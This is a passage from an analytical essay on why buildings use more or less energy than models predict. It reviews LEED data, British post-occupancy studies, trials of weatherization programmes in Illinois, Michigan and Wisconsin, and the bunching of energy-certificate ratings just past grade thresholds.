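The sample consisted of volunteers. The US Green Building Council invited all 552 buildings certified under the main LEED scheme for new construction, and 121 (22%) supplied at least a year of energy data. Many others could not, often because they shared a meter with the rest of a campus. Turner and Frankel found that the participants resembled other LEED buildings in type, size and climate. They may still have differed in energy use, because owners of buildings that performed poorly had less reason to volunteer. The 92% figure may therefore be too favourable.

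Most of the public argument was about a different comparison, between LEED buildings and ordinary ones. Turner and Frankel reported that the median LEED building used 24% less energy per square foot than the average American commercial building. *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy?* (Scofield, 2009) repeats several critics' objection that comparing one group's median with another's mean is misleading, because a few very high users raise a mean much more than a median. The mean EUI of all 121 LEED buildings was higher than the national mean.

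Guy Newsham, Sandra Mancini and Benjamin Birt partly addressed this problem by matching each office-like LEED building with a similar non-LEED building. They concluded that the LEED buildings used 18 to 39% less energy per unit of floor area. Scofield repeated their analysis for the 35 LEED offices and changed only the weights. The LEED offices used 30% less energy than their matches when each building counted equally, but only 4% less when each square foot counted equally. The 12 offices that used more energy than their matches were mostly large and contained 68% of the floor area.

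Scofield's *Re-evaluation of the NBI LEED Energy Consumption Study* (2009) used a different method of comparison and found that the office-like LEED buildings used 10% less energy on site but no less primary energy, which includes the losses in generating and delivering electricity.

The two averages suit different purposes. A government that wants to know how much energy the programme saves in total should weight buildings by floor area, as Scofield does. A researcher who wants to know how often design teams are misled by inaccurate models has reason to count each building once. Scofield's 4% estimate is also very uncertain. The test results imply a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no saving or with a saving of 20%.

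Scofield compared LEED buildings with other buildings, not with their own predictions, so the reanalysis does not overturn the 92% figure. It does give a reason to check whether large buildings exceeded their predictions more often than small ones. If they did, the programme as a whole could have used more energy than predicted even though the typical building used less.

### Other collections of buildings

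Reviews that combine many studies tend to find more energy use than predicted. The averages vary a great deal from one collection to the next:

| Collection | Metered use compared with prediction | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Frankel and Turner: 71 office-like LEED buildings | 8% lower | Over half differ by more than 25% |
| Frankel and Turner: 20 high-energy LEED buildings | Median of 253 kBtu/sf against 110 | Wide |
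| van Dronkelaar and colleagues: 62 non-domestic buildings | 34% higher on average | SD of 55% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues: 17 studies of non-residential buildings | Median 14% higher | SD of 27% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues: 43 studies of homes | Median 30% higher | SD of 51% |

The average gap of 34% in the review by van Dronkelaar and colleagues would be too large to attribute to chance if its 62 buildings were a random sample, because the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. But reviewers can only use buildings that other people chose to investigate, and investigators may be drawn to buildings with problems. The predictions also mix compliance calculations with forecasts.

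Averages can be sensitive to outliers, even within one review. Mahdavi and colleagues report a mean gap of 55% over all the studies that quantified one, but 37% for homes and 16% for other buildings. Those two groups cover 60 of the 68 studies, so a few extreme results probably account for much of the difference. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Review of the building energy performance gap*, still describe the gap as not fully understood.

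Percentages can also make the gap look larger in efficient buildings. An error of 10 kilowatt-hours per square metre is 10% of a prediction of 100, but 33% of a prediction of 30. Mahdavi and colleagues suspected that this inflates the gaps reported for efficient buildings, but they could not test this because studies did not consistently record whether a building was standard or high-performance. A larger percentage gap in buildings with ambitious targets is therefore poor evidence of selection unless the gap in absolute units is also larger.

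The British PROBE studies (Post-occupancy Review of Buildings and their Engineering) examined fewer buildings but investigated causes more closely. From 1995, a research team revisited buildings that the *Building Services Journal* had featured when new. In *Assessing building performance in use 3*, Bordass, Cohen and colleagues (2001) compared the first 16. All but one had been presented as energy efficient, yet carbon emissions per square metre varied by a factor of six. The one building without that claim used the least energy of the air-conditioned offices. Most of the 16 used between 100 and 150 kilowatt-hours of gas per square metre, mainly for heating, while design estimates for British buildings were often around 50 or less.

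Bordass and colleagues traced much of the excess to things designers had left out or assumed too favourably. Design estimates often omitted kitchens, computer rooms and office equipment, or covered them only sketchily. These items added 25 to 80% to the carbon emissions from heating, cooling, ventilation and lighting. Systems also ran for longer than expected. Occupants closed the blinds against glare and left the lights on. In one head office, a ventilation plant that served a quarter of the offices had to run all night because it also cooled two computer rooms.

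The Elizabeth Fry Building at the University of East Anglia provides something close to a before-and-after test. At first it used much more gas than it did later. Monitoring revealed problems with the controls, and the university extended its building management system to deal with them. Gas consumption then fell to under 40 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the lowest of the 16 buildings. The design had not changed, so the original excess cannot have come from choosing the wrong design.

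Selection could still favor designs that are prone to such faults. Bordass and colleagues found that more complex systems generally ran more wastefully. A model that assumes perfect control would leave out this waste, so a team that compared designs by their modeled scores would choose complex ones too readily. This remains a possibility, because the PROBE team did not study how designers had compared their options. The team did find that designers tended to focus on specific low-energy features and could lose sight of overall performance.

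PROBE is also the usual source for the common claim that buildings use twice as much energy as predicted. CIBSE's *The Performance Gap*, a note from the British institution of building services engineers, attributes this finding to PROBE's reviews of 23 buildings. The 2001 paper on the first 16 mostly compares the buildings with benchmarks and with one another. It gives no average ratio of metered to predicted use, so the factor of two is best treated as a rough impression.

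A later British programme monitored 48 non-domestic buildings and 59 residential projects. According to Construction Management's *£8m performance gap review shows wild variations*, carbon emissions in the worst case were ten times what the designers had intended. The investigators again found poor commissioning (the testing and adjustment of systems before handover) and low-energy systems that interfered with one another.

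### Homes that use less than predicted

Older homes, by contrast, often use less energy than predicted. Cozza (2020) cites several national studies, including one of 923 French residential buildings, that agree that standard calculations strongly overestimate heating energy in older housing. Researchers call this the prebound effect because it is present before any renovation, while rebound follows one. In the Swiss certificates that Cozza and colleagues analysed, as in the LEED sample, the gap reverses for the most efficient buildings, which use more energy than predicted.

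In the studies Mahdavi and colleagues reviewed, the main explanation given for the prebound effect is that households with low incomes or in fuel poverty cannot afford to heat their homes to the assumed temperature. Overstated heat loss from old walls probably contributes too, as do random rating errors, because homes rated too harshly are more likely to end up in the lowest bands.

The distinction matters when a renovation saves less energy than predicted. If the household could not afford to heat its home properly before, part of the missing saving may have gone into warmer rooms, which is a real benefit. If the calculation overstated the heat loss through the walls, the missing saving was never available and the household gets nothing in its place.

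The prebound effect arises without optimization, but it creates an opportunity for selection to do damage later. Take two homes with calculated energy use of 300 and 200 kilowatt-hours per square metre, whose meters record 180 and 170. Suppose a renovation would bring each home down to 100 in the model and 110 at the meter:

| | Predicted saving | Real saving | Realization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
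| Home calculated at 300 | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Home calculated at 200 | 100 | 60 | 60% |

A programme that ranks homes by predicted savings would choose the first home. That is the right choice if both renovations cost the same, but the programme would get about a third of the predicted saving. If the first renovation cost 50% more, it would still rank higher on the model's predictions, but the second would save more energy for the money.

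### The debate over occupants

Researchers often attribute the gap to occupant behaviour. One argument is that better insulation and equipment have reduced the other sources of error, so occupants account for a larger share of what remains. Mahdavi and Berger (2024), in *Ten questions regarding buildings, occupants and the energy performance gap*, doubt that the evidence supports this view. They describe an assessment of 51 studies, 98% of which reported occupants as the main contributor, but only three of which had high-quality evidence.

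The assessment graded each study on its data, its corrections for factors such as weather, and how it identified causes of the gap. Most studies recorded energy use by the month or year, which is too coarse to show whether someone left a window open on a cold night. The three highest-graded studies found smaller and less variable gaps than the others. Poor data and missing corrections may therefore inflate the reported gap, but three studies are too few to be sure.

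In their earlier review of 144 publications, Mahdavi and colleagues found that only 14% had quantitative data on both energy use and occupant behaviour. They also examined how 46 studies had identified a cause, and judged that 44% of these had assumed the cause. For example, a researcher might blame the daily habits that occupants described because they were consistent with high bills, without measuring them.

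Mahdavi and Berger explain why better evidence is hard to get. A randomized trial would need a control group of buildings without occupant behaviour, and it is unclear what that would mean. Even a fully automated building reflects somebody's idea of how occupants ought to behave. Studies of existing buildings have confounders, which affect both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, cold weather increases heat loss and also changes how people use their windows. The type of heating system affects energy use directly and also affects how often people adjust the thermostat.

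A common method is to put the actual weather and construction into the model and attribute the remaining gap to the occupants. Mahdavi and Berger accept that these corrections rule out some other explanations, but point out that they don't account for confounders. If a badly designed thermostat leads people to overheat a building, this method attributes the designer's mistake to occupant behaviour.

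Occupants may still be important. In the Swiss block of 82 flats, using measured inputs such as indoor temperature closed almost the whole gap. Mahdavi and Berger think it plausible that occupants considerably influence energy use, but they object to treating occupants as the main cause of the gap on the present evidence. The same objection would apply to a researcher who corrected for weather, construction and occupants and then attributed the rest of the gap to optimization.

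### How much selection could explain

We can infer little about the cause of the gap from its average size, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that every design team compares ten equally good designs and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Suppose also that the model's error varies from design to design with an SD of 16% of real energy use. The lowest of ten such predictions is, on average, 1.54 SDs too low, or about 25%. The finished building would then use about a third more energy than predicted, close to the 34% that van Dronkelaar and colleagues found.

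The assumed error is not extreme, because the gaps in their review had an SD of 55%. However, most of that variation may come from errors shared by all designs for one building, such as wrong opening hours, which do not affect which design is selected. If the error that differs between designs had an SD of only 3%, selection would produce a gap of about 5%. Equipment omitted from the predictions could produce the whole average gap without any selection, since kitchens, computer rooms and office equipment in the PROBE buildings added 25 to 80% to emissions from the building services.

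To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many designs each team compared, whether it used the model's scores to decide, and how much the model's errors differed between those designs. The datasets of finished buildings lack this information because they contain only one prediction and one metered result for the design that the owner built.

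## Trials of home retrofit programmes that let a model choose the work

American weatherization programmes, unlike most collections of finished buildings, have written rules for using an energy model's results to choose the work a crew does. The federal Weatherization Assistance Program has improved more than 7 million low-income homes since 1976, typically with insulation, air sealing or a new furnace. It pays for an energy-saving measure only if a model calculates that the savings will cover the cost.

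The most detailed evidence comes from Illinois, where *Decomposing the Wedge between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's projections with energy bills.

### How the Illinois programme selects measures

An auditor visits the home, tests how airtight it is, and records its insulation, windows, floor area and heating system. These data go into an engineering model called WeatherWorks. Christensen and colleagues set out the selection routine in their 2021 working paper:

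1. The program calculates which possible measure has the highest savings-to-investment ratio and puts it at the top of the list.
2. It assumes that a crew has installed this measure and reruns the model to find the next best one.
3. It repeats this until it has ranked every option.

The local agency must work down the list until the money runs out or the ratio falls below 1.0. WeatherWorks turns the list directly into a work order for the contractor. The model uses no energy bills, so the routine doesn't check its results against the household's actual consumption.

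The ratio is the value of the savings over the measure's lifetime divided by its cost:

savings-to-investment ratio = first-year saving × present-worth factor / cost

The present-worth factor adds up the yearly savings, discounts later years at 3% and allows for rising fuel prices. With constant fuel prices and the 25-year life that WeatherWorks assumes for insulation, the factor is (1 − 1.03^−25) / 0.03, or about 17.4. Suppose insulating the walls of a home costs $1,000 and the model projects a saving of $90 a year. The ratio is 1.57, and the programme pays for the work. If the insulation really saves $45 a year, the ratio is 0.78, and the programme should not have funded it by its own rule. The break-even saving is about $57 a year, or 64% of the projection.

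Rerunning the model after each measure prevents double counting, since a new furnace saves less in a home that needs less heat. But it also carries errors forward. Suppose a home uses 100 units of gas, and the model calculates that wall insulation will save 30. A furnace that cuts the remaining use by 20% would then save 14 units. If the insulation really saves only 15 units, the furnace would save 17, so overestimating the insulation's savings leads the model to underestimate the furnace's.

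### Projected and measured savings in Illinois

Christensen and colleagues obtained gas and electricity bills for over 9,800 homes that the programme treated between 2009 and 2016. To estimate how much energy each home would have used without the work, they trained a machine-learning model on bills from before the work and data on the weather, the building and the household. They used homes still waiting for treatment to track how energy use was changing in the meantime. They calculated the realized saving as the model's predicted use minus the use on the bills.

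The homes were not assigned at random, but households had little control over when the work took place, and waiting times ranged from under 20 days to more than a year. The comparison seems sound because predicted and actual use matched closely before the work and the difference between them remained stable afterwards.

WeatherWorks projected an average saving of 29%, but the homes saved 15%, a realization rate of about 51%. The model also overestimated how much energy many homes used before the work. In homes with low consumption, its estimate was up to 5.5 times the metered use.

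Christensen and colleagues call the projected percentage saving minus the realized one the "wedge". They calculated how it varied with spending on each measure, comparing homes with similar buildings, households, weather and contractors:

| Spending | Wedge compared with similar homes that spent nothing on the measure |
|---|---|
| Wall insulation, above $300 | 13 to 20 percentage points larger |
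| Windows, above $1,400 | 5 to 8 points larger |
| Attic insulation, highest spending group | 5 points larger |
| Air sealing | Little difference |
| Furnace replacement | 2 to 4 points smaller |

Fewer than a third of the homes received wall insulation, yet the average wedge between projected and actual savings across the sample would be 26 to 34% smaller if wall insulation did not add to it. If anything, the projections underestimated the savings from furnace replacement, though not all the estimates for it are statistically significant. A programme that ranks measures by these projections will tend to buy too much wall insulation and too few furnaces.

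An earlier analysis of the same programme found that the insulation reduced gas use by 4 to 9%. In the terms used for Goodhart's law, this is disappointment rather than harm, at least for energy use. The effect on the budget may be worse, because money spent on overrated insulation is not available for other work. Christensen and colleagues found that the homes with the best returns had more spending on other kinds of insulation, but not on wall insulation.

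### Model bias, workmanship and rebound

Christensen and colleagues estimated an upper bound for each of three possible causes of the wedge. Model bias could account for up to 41% of it (confidence interval 24 to 57%). They got this figure by calculating how large the wedge would be if spending on the five main measures did not change it. They define model bias broadly, to include wrong assumptions in WeatherWorks, auditors' measurement errors, and hidden features of a house that make a retrofit less effective.

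Workmanship could account for up to 43% of the wedge, with an interval of 28 to 57%. The homes had 97 contractors, some of whom consistently achieved larger savings than others. To avoid mistaking a lucky year for good work, Christensen and colleagues predicted each contractor's quality from the previous year's savings. They calculated that the wedge would fall from 15.4 to 8.8 points if every contractor matched the 95th percentile.

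The 43% reduction depends heavily on this demanding benchmark. If every contractor matched the 75th percentile instead, the wedge would shrink by only 16%. The 43% is therefore an estimate of how much near-perfect work might shrink the wedge, not the share of it that careless work caused.

Rebound could account for about 6% of the gap. Christensen and colleagues had no indoor temperatures for the Illinois homes, so they used temperature logger data from a study of weatherized homes across 35 states. Those homes became 0.3°F (about 0.2°C) warmer on average. The 6% is based on a slightly larger increase of 0.4°F.

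The three figures add up to 90%, but they are not shares of one total, because each comes from a separate hypothetical and the causes can overlap. For example, if bad contractors did the most damage when insulating walls, the same missing savings would count under both model bias and workmanship. Christensen and colleagues checked this and found that contractor quality explained little of the problem with wall insulation.

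This breakdown does not separate out the effect of selection. If auditors' errors influence which measures the programme installs, the resulting shortfall is counted as model bias, along with any error that would have occurred whatever the programme installed.

### The randomized trial in Michigan

The Illinois results depend on a statistical prediction of what homes would have used without treatment. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, used random assignment instead. They could not deny eligible households access to a federal programme, so they randomly chose about a quarter of roughly 30,000 Michigan households and encouraged them to apply. Their field staff made almost 7,000 initial home visits and helped with the paperwork. Even so, only about 6% of the encouraged households had their homes weatherized, compared with less than 1% of the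 others.

To estimate the effect of the work, Fowlie and colleagues in essence divided the difference in energy use between the two groups by the difference in participation. They found that weatherization reduced a home's energy use by about 20%. With a participation difference of 5 percentage points, this corresponds to a difference of about 1% between the groups. The design protects against biased comparisons, but the estimate depends on a small difference.

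Michigan's audit tool, NEAT, used a test similar to the one in Illinois, requiring each measure to return at least a dollar for every dollar spent. For households that took part because of the encouragement, the tool projected savings of 56 million British thermal units a year, about 16,400 kilowatt-hours. Measured savings were 17 million, or about 5,000 kilowatt-hours. The realization rate was about 31% in energy. It was higher in money, at 36%, because electricity costs more per unit and its savings came closer to the projections. The projected savings over the life of the work were worth $9,810 per home, more than twice the average cost of $4,585. The realized savings were worth about $2,349, about half the cost.

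Rebound does not seem to explain the shortfall. Surveyors measured indoor temperatures and found that weatherized homes were 0.65°F (0.4°C) warmer than comparable homes, a difference that could be due to chance. Thermostats in the weatherized homes were set slightly lower. Fowlie and colleagues also found no link between realization rates and a contractor's experience in the programme. They describe their measure of experience as imperfect, so this is weak evidence against the Illinois finding on workmanship.

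They think the most likely explanation is that NEAT systematically overstates savings. Its estimate of gas use before the work, for example, was more than 25% above the metered figure. That error alone is too small to explain the result, because a baseline 25% too high would still have given a realization rate of 80% if NEAT had been right about the percentage saved. NEAT also projected that gas use would fall by 46%, more than twice the measured fall in total energy use.

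Fowlie and colleagues randomized the encouragement to apply, but the programme still used NEAT to choose the measures in every treated home. The trial is therefore good evidence that the projections were too high for the work the programme did, but it can't show how accurate they would have been for work chosen in another way.

### Homeowners' choices in Wisconsin

*Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2017, revised January 2024) studied two Wisconsin programmes in which homeowners chose the measures themselves after reading the model's predictions. A consultant audited each home and gave the owner a ranked list of possible improvements with their costs, predicted savings and savings-to-investment ratios. Homeowners could ignore the ranking, and they carried out about half of the proposed investments.

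One sample report, for a Milwaukee house, lists insulation for the attic's knee walls first, with a ratio of 4.2. Wall insulation for $3,400 has a ratio of 1.3, and new windows for $11,500 come last at 0.1. Five of the nine measures have a ratio of at least 1.0. If each saved 68% of the predicted amount, the average realization rate that Allcott and Greenstone found, three of the five would fall below 1.0.

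This study is also partly randomized. Allcott and Greenstone randomly varied letters and audit subsidies among 101,881 households, and a $100 subsidy increased the share that had an audit by 0.59 percentage points. But they had energy bills only for households that had an audit, so they estimated savings by comparing each home's energy use before and after its audit with that of homes audited at other times.

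The results differed greatly between fuels:

| | Predicted saving per year | Measured saving per year | Realization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | $122 | $43 | 35% |
| Electricity | $16 | $52 | 317% |
| Both | $138 | $94 | 68% |

The overall figure of 68% is probably too high. Allcott and Greenstone had already lowered the predictions by 15 to 20% to allow for rebound. Without this adjustment, their estimates imply a realization rate of about 59%, close to the 58% in earlier versions of the paper. The electricity savings may also include savings from new appliances that households bought outside the programme. The model did not predict these savings, so counting them would inflate the rate.

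The Wisconsin results also cast doubt on the idea that wall insulation is always the main problem. The gas shortfall there was significantly linked to a mixed group of measures, including air sealing, windows and water heaters, but not to insulation. The programmes used a different model, TREAT, and usually started from the household's energy bills, but this evidently did not prevent an overestimate of the gas savings.

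Homeowners who believe inflated predictions may pay for work they would otherwise have declined. In Allcott and Greenstone's online survey of 200 people, the average respondent expected 99% of the predicted savings. In their simulations of the programmes, each dollar of subsidy produced $0.93 in benefits if households trusted the predictions and $1.01 if they knew the true savings. The difference is an estimate of the benefit lost when people rely on an over-optimistic model, although it depends on the simulation's assumptions about how households decide.

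### Other evaluations

Allcott and Greenstone list seven peer-reviewed studies of home retrofit programmes, including those in Illinois and Michigan. Their realization rates range from 29% to about 90% and average 55%. Shortfalls are therefore common, but their size varies too much for a single correction factor to work everywhere.

Measured savings can also be a poor guide to later projects, as recent evidence from Rhode Island shows. *IESF Impact Evaluation* (2025), a study of the state's programme for low-income households, found average gas savings of 93 therms a year (about 2,700 kilowatt-hours) for homes treated in 2021 and 2022. The previous evaluation had found 124 therms for homes treated in 2015 and 2016. A planner who used the old figure, which came from bills, would have overestimated the new savings by a third. Both figures are measurements, so an energy model's errors cannot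 directly explain the drop.

Older evaluations call for more caution. Georgia Tech describes a review of 17 evaluations of low-income weatherization over five decades, many of which had control groups distorted by selection. This distortion arises when, for example, households that complete an application differ from those that give up, and it is separate from the selection involved in choosing measures by their scores. In Michigan, a non-randomized comparison among applicants estimated savings of 8 to 10%, about half the trial's estimate.

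### What selection adds to model bias

None of these studies isolates the optimizer's curse, because none includes a group of homes where someone chose the measures without regard to the model's results. The wall insulation example shows why such a group matters. In both cases below, the programme funds homes with a predicted saving above the break-even figure of $57 a year:

| | Homes chosen at random | Homes the programme funds |
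|---|---|---|
| The model doubles every saving | $60 predicted, $30 real | $90 predicted, $45 real |
| The model is right on average, with large random errors | $45 predicted, $45 real | $90 predicted, $45 real |

An evaluator who sees only the funded homes would find a realization rate of 50% in both cases. Choosing homes at random would also give 50% in the first case, but 100% in the second. Selection therefore causes the entire shortfall in the second case.

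The second case requires a very noisy model. If every home would really save $45, the errors would need a standard deviation of about $46, as large as the saving itself. Even with a standard deviation of $23, selection alone would reduce the realization rate to 63%. The effect also depends on how many of the candidates deserve funding. If every home would really save $90, the same errors would reduce the rate only to about 96%, because the programme would fund nearly all the homes anyway.

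Some of the evidence suggests that predictions would be biased even if measures were chosen at random. NEAT overestimated gas use in Michigan homes before it had selected any measures for them. The Illinois results also suggest that selection is not the only cause. If it were, random error would tend to make every kind of chosen measure fall short, but furnace replacements did not.

However, selection probably does the most damage with wall insulation, because an auditor can look up a furnace's efficiency rating but usually can't see inside a wall. Suppose auditors record some insulated walls as empty and an equal number of empty walls as insulated. These errors cancel across all homes, but the programme will insulate the walls wrongly recorded as empty and skip those wrongly recorded as insulated, so the errors in the homes that get the work will be mainly in one direction. Some of the 13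 to 20 extra points in Illinois could have arisen this way, but the study can't show how many.

The errors also appear to change which projects look best. A follow-up study, *Energy Efficiency Can Deliver for Climate Policy* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2024), reports that targeting retrofits by predictions based on past measured savings would raise net social benefits from $0.93 to $1.23 per dollar. If the engineering model had simply exaggerated every saving by the same percentage, it would have ranked the projects correctly, and only the cut-off would have been wrong.

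A lottery would separate the two explanations most clearly. An agency would record the predicted saving for every candidate measure, including those it would normally reject. It would then choose measures at random in some homes and by their ratios in the others, and compare the average errors. To avoid wasting money, the agency could limit the lottery to measures with ratios between, say, 0.7 and 1.3, but the result would then apply only to choices near the cut-off.

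A cheaper option would be to have a second auditor inspect each home without seeing the first auditor's results, after the programme has chosen measures from the first audit. Suppose the chosen insulation has an average predicted saving of $90 from the first audit and $70 from the second, and the bills show a saving of $45. The $20 difference between audits would be the effect of selecting on the first auditor's errors. The remaining $25 would come from the model, the workmanship, the occupants, or features of the house that both auditors missed, so some of it could still be due to selection.

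Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which developed NEAT, once ran a field test that varied how retrofit work was chosen. *The North Carolina Field Test* (Sharp, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 1994) examined a preliminary version of a new weatherization audit. It reports that the two approaches in the test led to similar amounts of attic and floor insulation but very different amounts of wall insulation and storm windows. A modern version could compare the bills of two such groups and run the same model on every home in both. If the model's error for wall insulation were larger in the group it had chosen for that work, the difference would directly estimate how much selection adds to the error.

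## Energy ratings that cluster just past a threshold

An Irish home with a calculated energy use of 224 kilowatt-hours per square metre gets a C3 on its energy certificate, while one with 226 gets a D1. The calculated difference is small, but a seller has good reason to want the C3. If owners or assessors aim for the better grade, ratings should bunch just below the boundary. Economists first studied such bunching in income tax, where people cluster just below the income at which a higher rate begins.

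### How to measure bunching

Hyland, Alberini and Lyons (2016), in *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Labeling*, a study from Trinity College Dublin, use a method from tax research:

1. They sort the homes into bins one kilowatt-hour wide and count the homes in each bin.
2. They leave out the bins near a boundary and fit a smooth curve to the others. The curve estimates how many homes each omitted bin would contain if the boundary did not exist.
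3. They subtract this estimate from the actual count. The excess on the favourable side should roughly equal the shortfall on the other side, because the extra homes must have come from somewhere.

Suppose the curve predicts 100 homes in every bin around a boundary at 225, but the five bins just below it contain 110, 120, 130, 160 and 180 homes, a total of 700 instead of 500. The ten bins above it contain 800 instead of 1,000. About 200 homes therefore seem to have crossed the boundary, or 29% of the 700 just below it.

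This method can only detect changes near a boundary. If an assessor made every home look 20 kilowatt-hours better, the whole curve would shift and no spike would appear. A spike also doesn't show why the homes moved. A rating can improve in at least four ways, and they have different consequences for the building:

| How the rating improves | Change in the building | What a second inspector would find |
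|---|---|---|
| The owner fits efficient lamps to reach the next grade | Small improvement | The lamps are there |
| The assessor picks the more favourable of two permitted assumptions | None | The inputs follow the rules |
| The assessor records efficient lamps that don't exist | None | Ordinary lamps |
| The government changes the scoring rule | None | The same building as before |

Replacing a permitted default with evidence can make a rating more accurate. Suppose an assessor has no proof of a home's loft insulation and enters the default value, which gives a rating of 227. Because the home is so close to the boundary, the assessor asks the owner to look for the invoice, and the rating becomes 222, with every input now true. But if assessors ask for invoices only when a home narrowly misses a better grade, ratings will bunch just past the threshold even though no one has improved a home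 or lied about it.

### The disagreement over Irish homes

Hyland and colleagues matched certificates to 77,444 homes sold between 2010 and early 2015. They found bunching at all twelve boundaries they examined. The largest excess, 817 homes, was at the boundary between C3 and D1. Bunching was stronger at boundaries where the letter changed than at those within the same letter, such as between C2 and C3. The excess across all twelve boundaries totals about 3,400 homes, or 4.4% of the sample.

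Hyland and colleagues attribute the clustering to lenient assessors, mainly because it was strongest among existing homes. A builder can adjust a design to reach a grade, but the researchers doubt that owners make small repairs for this purpose. Assessors charge a flat fee and gain nothing directly from a higher sale price, so the researchers speculate that assessors want to please sellers, who may recommend them to others. Sellers may overestimate what a better grade is worth, since the price differences between neighbouring grades were often too small to distinguish from chance.

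In *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values*, Collins and Curtis (2018) reach a different conclusion about homes that received Irish retrofit grants. These homes' ratings showed bunching after the work but not before it. About 4.5% of assessments, or 5,100, were in the bunched areas. Homes just on the favourable side of a boundary also had noticeably more low-energy lighting than other homes. Collins and Curtis think the simplest explanation is that owners installed it to reach the next grade. The assessment software displays the grade throughout the visit, so an assessor can tell an owner that a few new lamps would be enough.

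The same display lets an assessor adjust the inputs until the grade changes. Collins and Curtis list low-energy lighting among the inputs an assessor could alter without detection unless someone audits the home. They looked for signs of misconduct and found none. Among assessors with at least 300 assessments, nobody was unusually likely to give ratings close to a boundary, and bunching had little relation to how competitive the local market was. These findings make it less likely that a few dishonest assessors caused the bunching, but the tests would not detect mild leniency shared by most assessors.

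Ratings from before the work are a limited comparison because the assessor estimates them during the same visit, after the work is finished, and the grant doesn't depend on them. Nobody therefore has much reason to improve them, honestly or otherwise. Similarly, Hyland and colleagues found no comparable bunching in social housing, where landlords don't use the rating to charge more rent. Both comparisons suggest that incentives, not the software, cause the bunching, but someone would have to inspect the homes to tell real improvements, such as new lamps, from false entries.

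Even if every bunched rating were false, the effect on the average performance gap would be tiny. If 4.5% of ratings were too low by 5 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the average rating would be too low by about 0.2, which is less than 0.1% of the average calculated energy use in the sample of Irish sales. Bunching matters more as evidence that people respond to the score, because people willing to change inputs near a boundary may also change them where this method cannot detect it.

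### Competition among French assessors

House sellers in France have a financial reason to want a better grade. Civel, Creti and colleagues (2023), in *Pursuing the green nudge premium?*, matched over 1.5 million certificates to property sales. Houses rated D sold for about 4% more than similar houses rated E. That would be €8,000 on a €200,000 house, while an assessment costs €150 to €250. Prices also jumped at the boundaries between grades, where calculated energy use hardly differs, so buyers seem to pay for the letter itself.

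The certificates bunched at these boundaries, but the recorded characteristics of the homes did not jump there. This is some evidence that real improvements did not cause the bunching, although small ones such as new lamps may not appear in the records. A later paper, *Certification, Manipulation and Competition* (Civel, Creti and colleagues, 2025), found that manipulation was more likely where assessors faced more competition. Because sellers choose and pay the assessor, a lenient one can attract more clients. Buyers then pay a premium for a grade the home may not deserve.

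The link with competition is harder to explain by honest improvements, but it isn't proof of misreporting, because busy housing markets may attract more assessors and also give owners more reason to improve their homes. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, a study of vehicle inspections in Chile, supports the French interpretation. It reports that misreporting emerged as soon as competition was introduced.

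More recent French data show bunching where the energy score determines the label. A French home gets one grade for energy and one for greenhouse gas emissions, and the worse of the two goes on the label. For 94% of homes that mainly use electricity, the energy grade alone determines the label. Chapusot and Mengus (2026), in *Le double standard des DPE*, found that bunching at the energy boundaries mostly involves these homes. At the boundaries between D and G, homes just on the favourable side used 46% more electricity per square metre than those just on the other side. They argue that this limits the social cost of manipulation because, in their view, the rules unfairly penalize electric heating. A buyer may still be paying for a better grade than the home should have received under those rules.

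The French parliamentary question *Conséquences CSO dans le cadre de la certification des DPE* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) puts the average cost of checking a home in person at €1,200, several times the price of the assessment. The government uses statistics to decide which assessors to examine. One indicator identifies those who most often replace certificates they have already issued, since mass corrections may be favours to clients.

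### A cluster in the English housing survey

The best evidence for real improvements comes from England, where inspectors with no connection to the sale rated the homes. Comerford, Lange and Moro (2018), in *Proof of Concept that Requiring Energy Labels for Dwellings Can Induce Retrofitting*, used a government survey of more than 16,000 homes. The 2009 survey, conducted after certificates became compulsory, had a cluster at 55 points, the lowest score in band D, with about 5 more homes per thousand than a smooth curve predicted. The 2003 survey had no such cluster.

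The cluster was larger among homes whose residents had moved in during the previous year. These homes had probably needed a certificate because of the move. Of every thousand such homes, 17 more than expected scored 55 and 8 fewer than expected scored 54. Comerford and colleagues suggest that sellers who learned that their home scored 54 made a cheap improvement. Efficient lamps costing about £40 could add two points, while a D-rated home sold for about £1,245 more than an E-rated one. Because the survey was anonymous, neither residents nor surveyors had much reason to inflate the score.

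This result warrants caution. The group of recent movers contained only 1,526 homes, so the excess at 55 amounts to about 26 homes. The cluster also appears at only one boundary. Comerford and colleagues think this is because cheap improvements are most common in the middle of the scale, whereas false reporting should appear at every boundary or where the benefit is greatest. Hyland and colleagues examined scores from the same 2009 survey and saw no spikes.

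The sharpness of the cluster is also puzzling. Crawley and colleagues found that repeat ratings of a British home often differ by several points. Even if the survey's scores differed from the sellers' certificates by a random error with a standard deviation of only 2 points, just a fifth of the homes that sellers had brought to exactly 55 would score 55 again. Many of the others would score 54 and help fill the gap there. The surveyors worked carefully, spending about an hour on each home, but they would have had to agree with ordinary assessors remarkably often to reproduce such a narrow cluster.

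None of these studies of homes compared individual ratings with meter readings, so they can't show whether homes just past a boundary use less energy. The difference would be hard to detect. At the Irish boundary of 225, a change of 5 kilowatt-hours is about 2% of a home's calculated energy use. If metered use varies between similar homes with a standard deviation of 50%, researchers would need roughly 10,000 homes on each side of the boundary to detect a 2% difference reliably. Reinspecting a few hundred homes would be a more practical way to find false inputs.

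### LEED's fixed plug loads

A rating scheme can limit manipulation by prescribing an input, but the prescribed value can then hide real differences. LEED did this with plug loads, the energy that computers and other plugged-in equipment use. Teams enter the same plug loads in the baseline model and in the model of their design, so these loads don't affect the number of units saved. They do affect the percentage, which determines the points. Suppose heating, cooling and lighting use 75 units in the baseline and 50 in the design:

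| Plug loads in both models | Baseline total | Design total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 60 | 29% |
| 25 | 100 | 75 | 25% |
| 75 | 150 | 125 | 17% |

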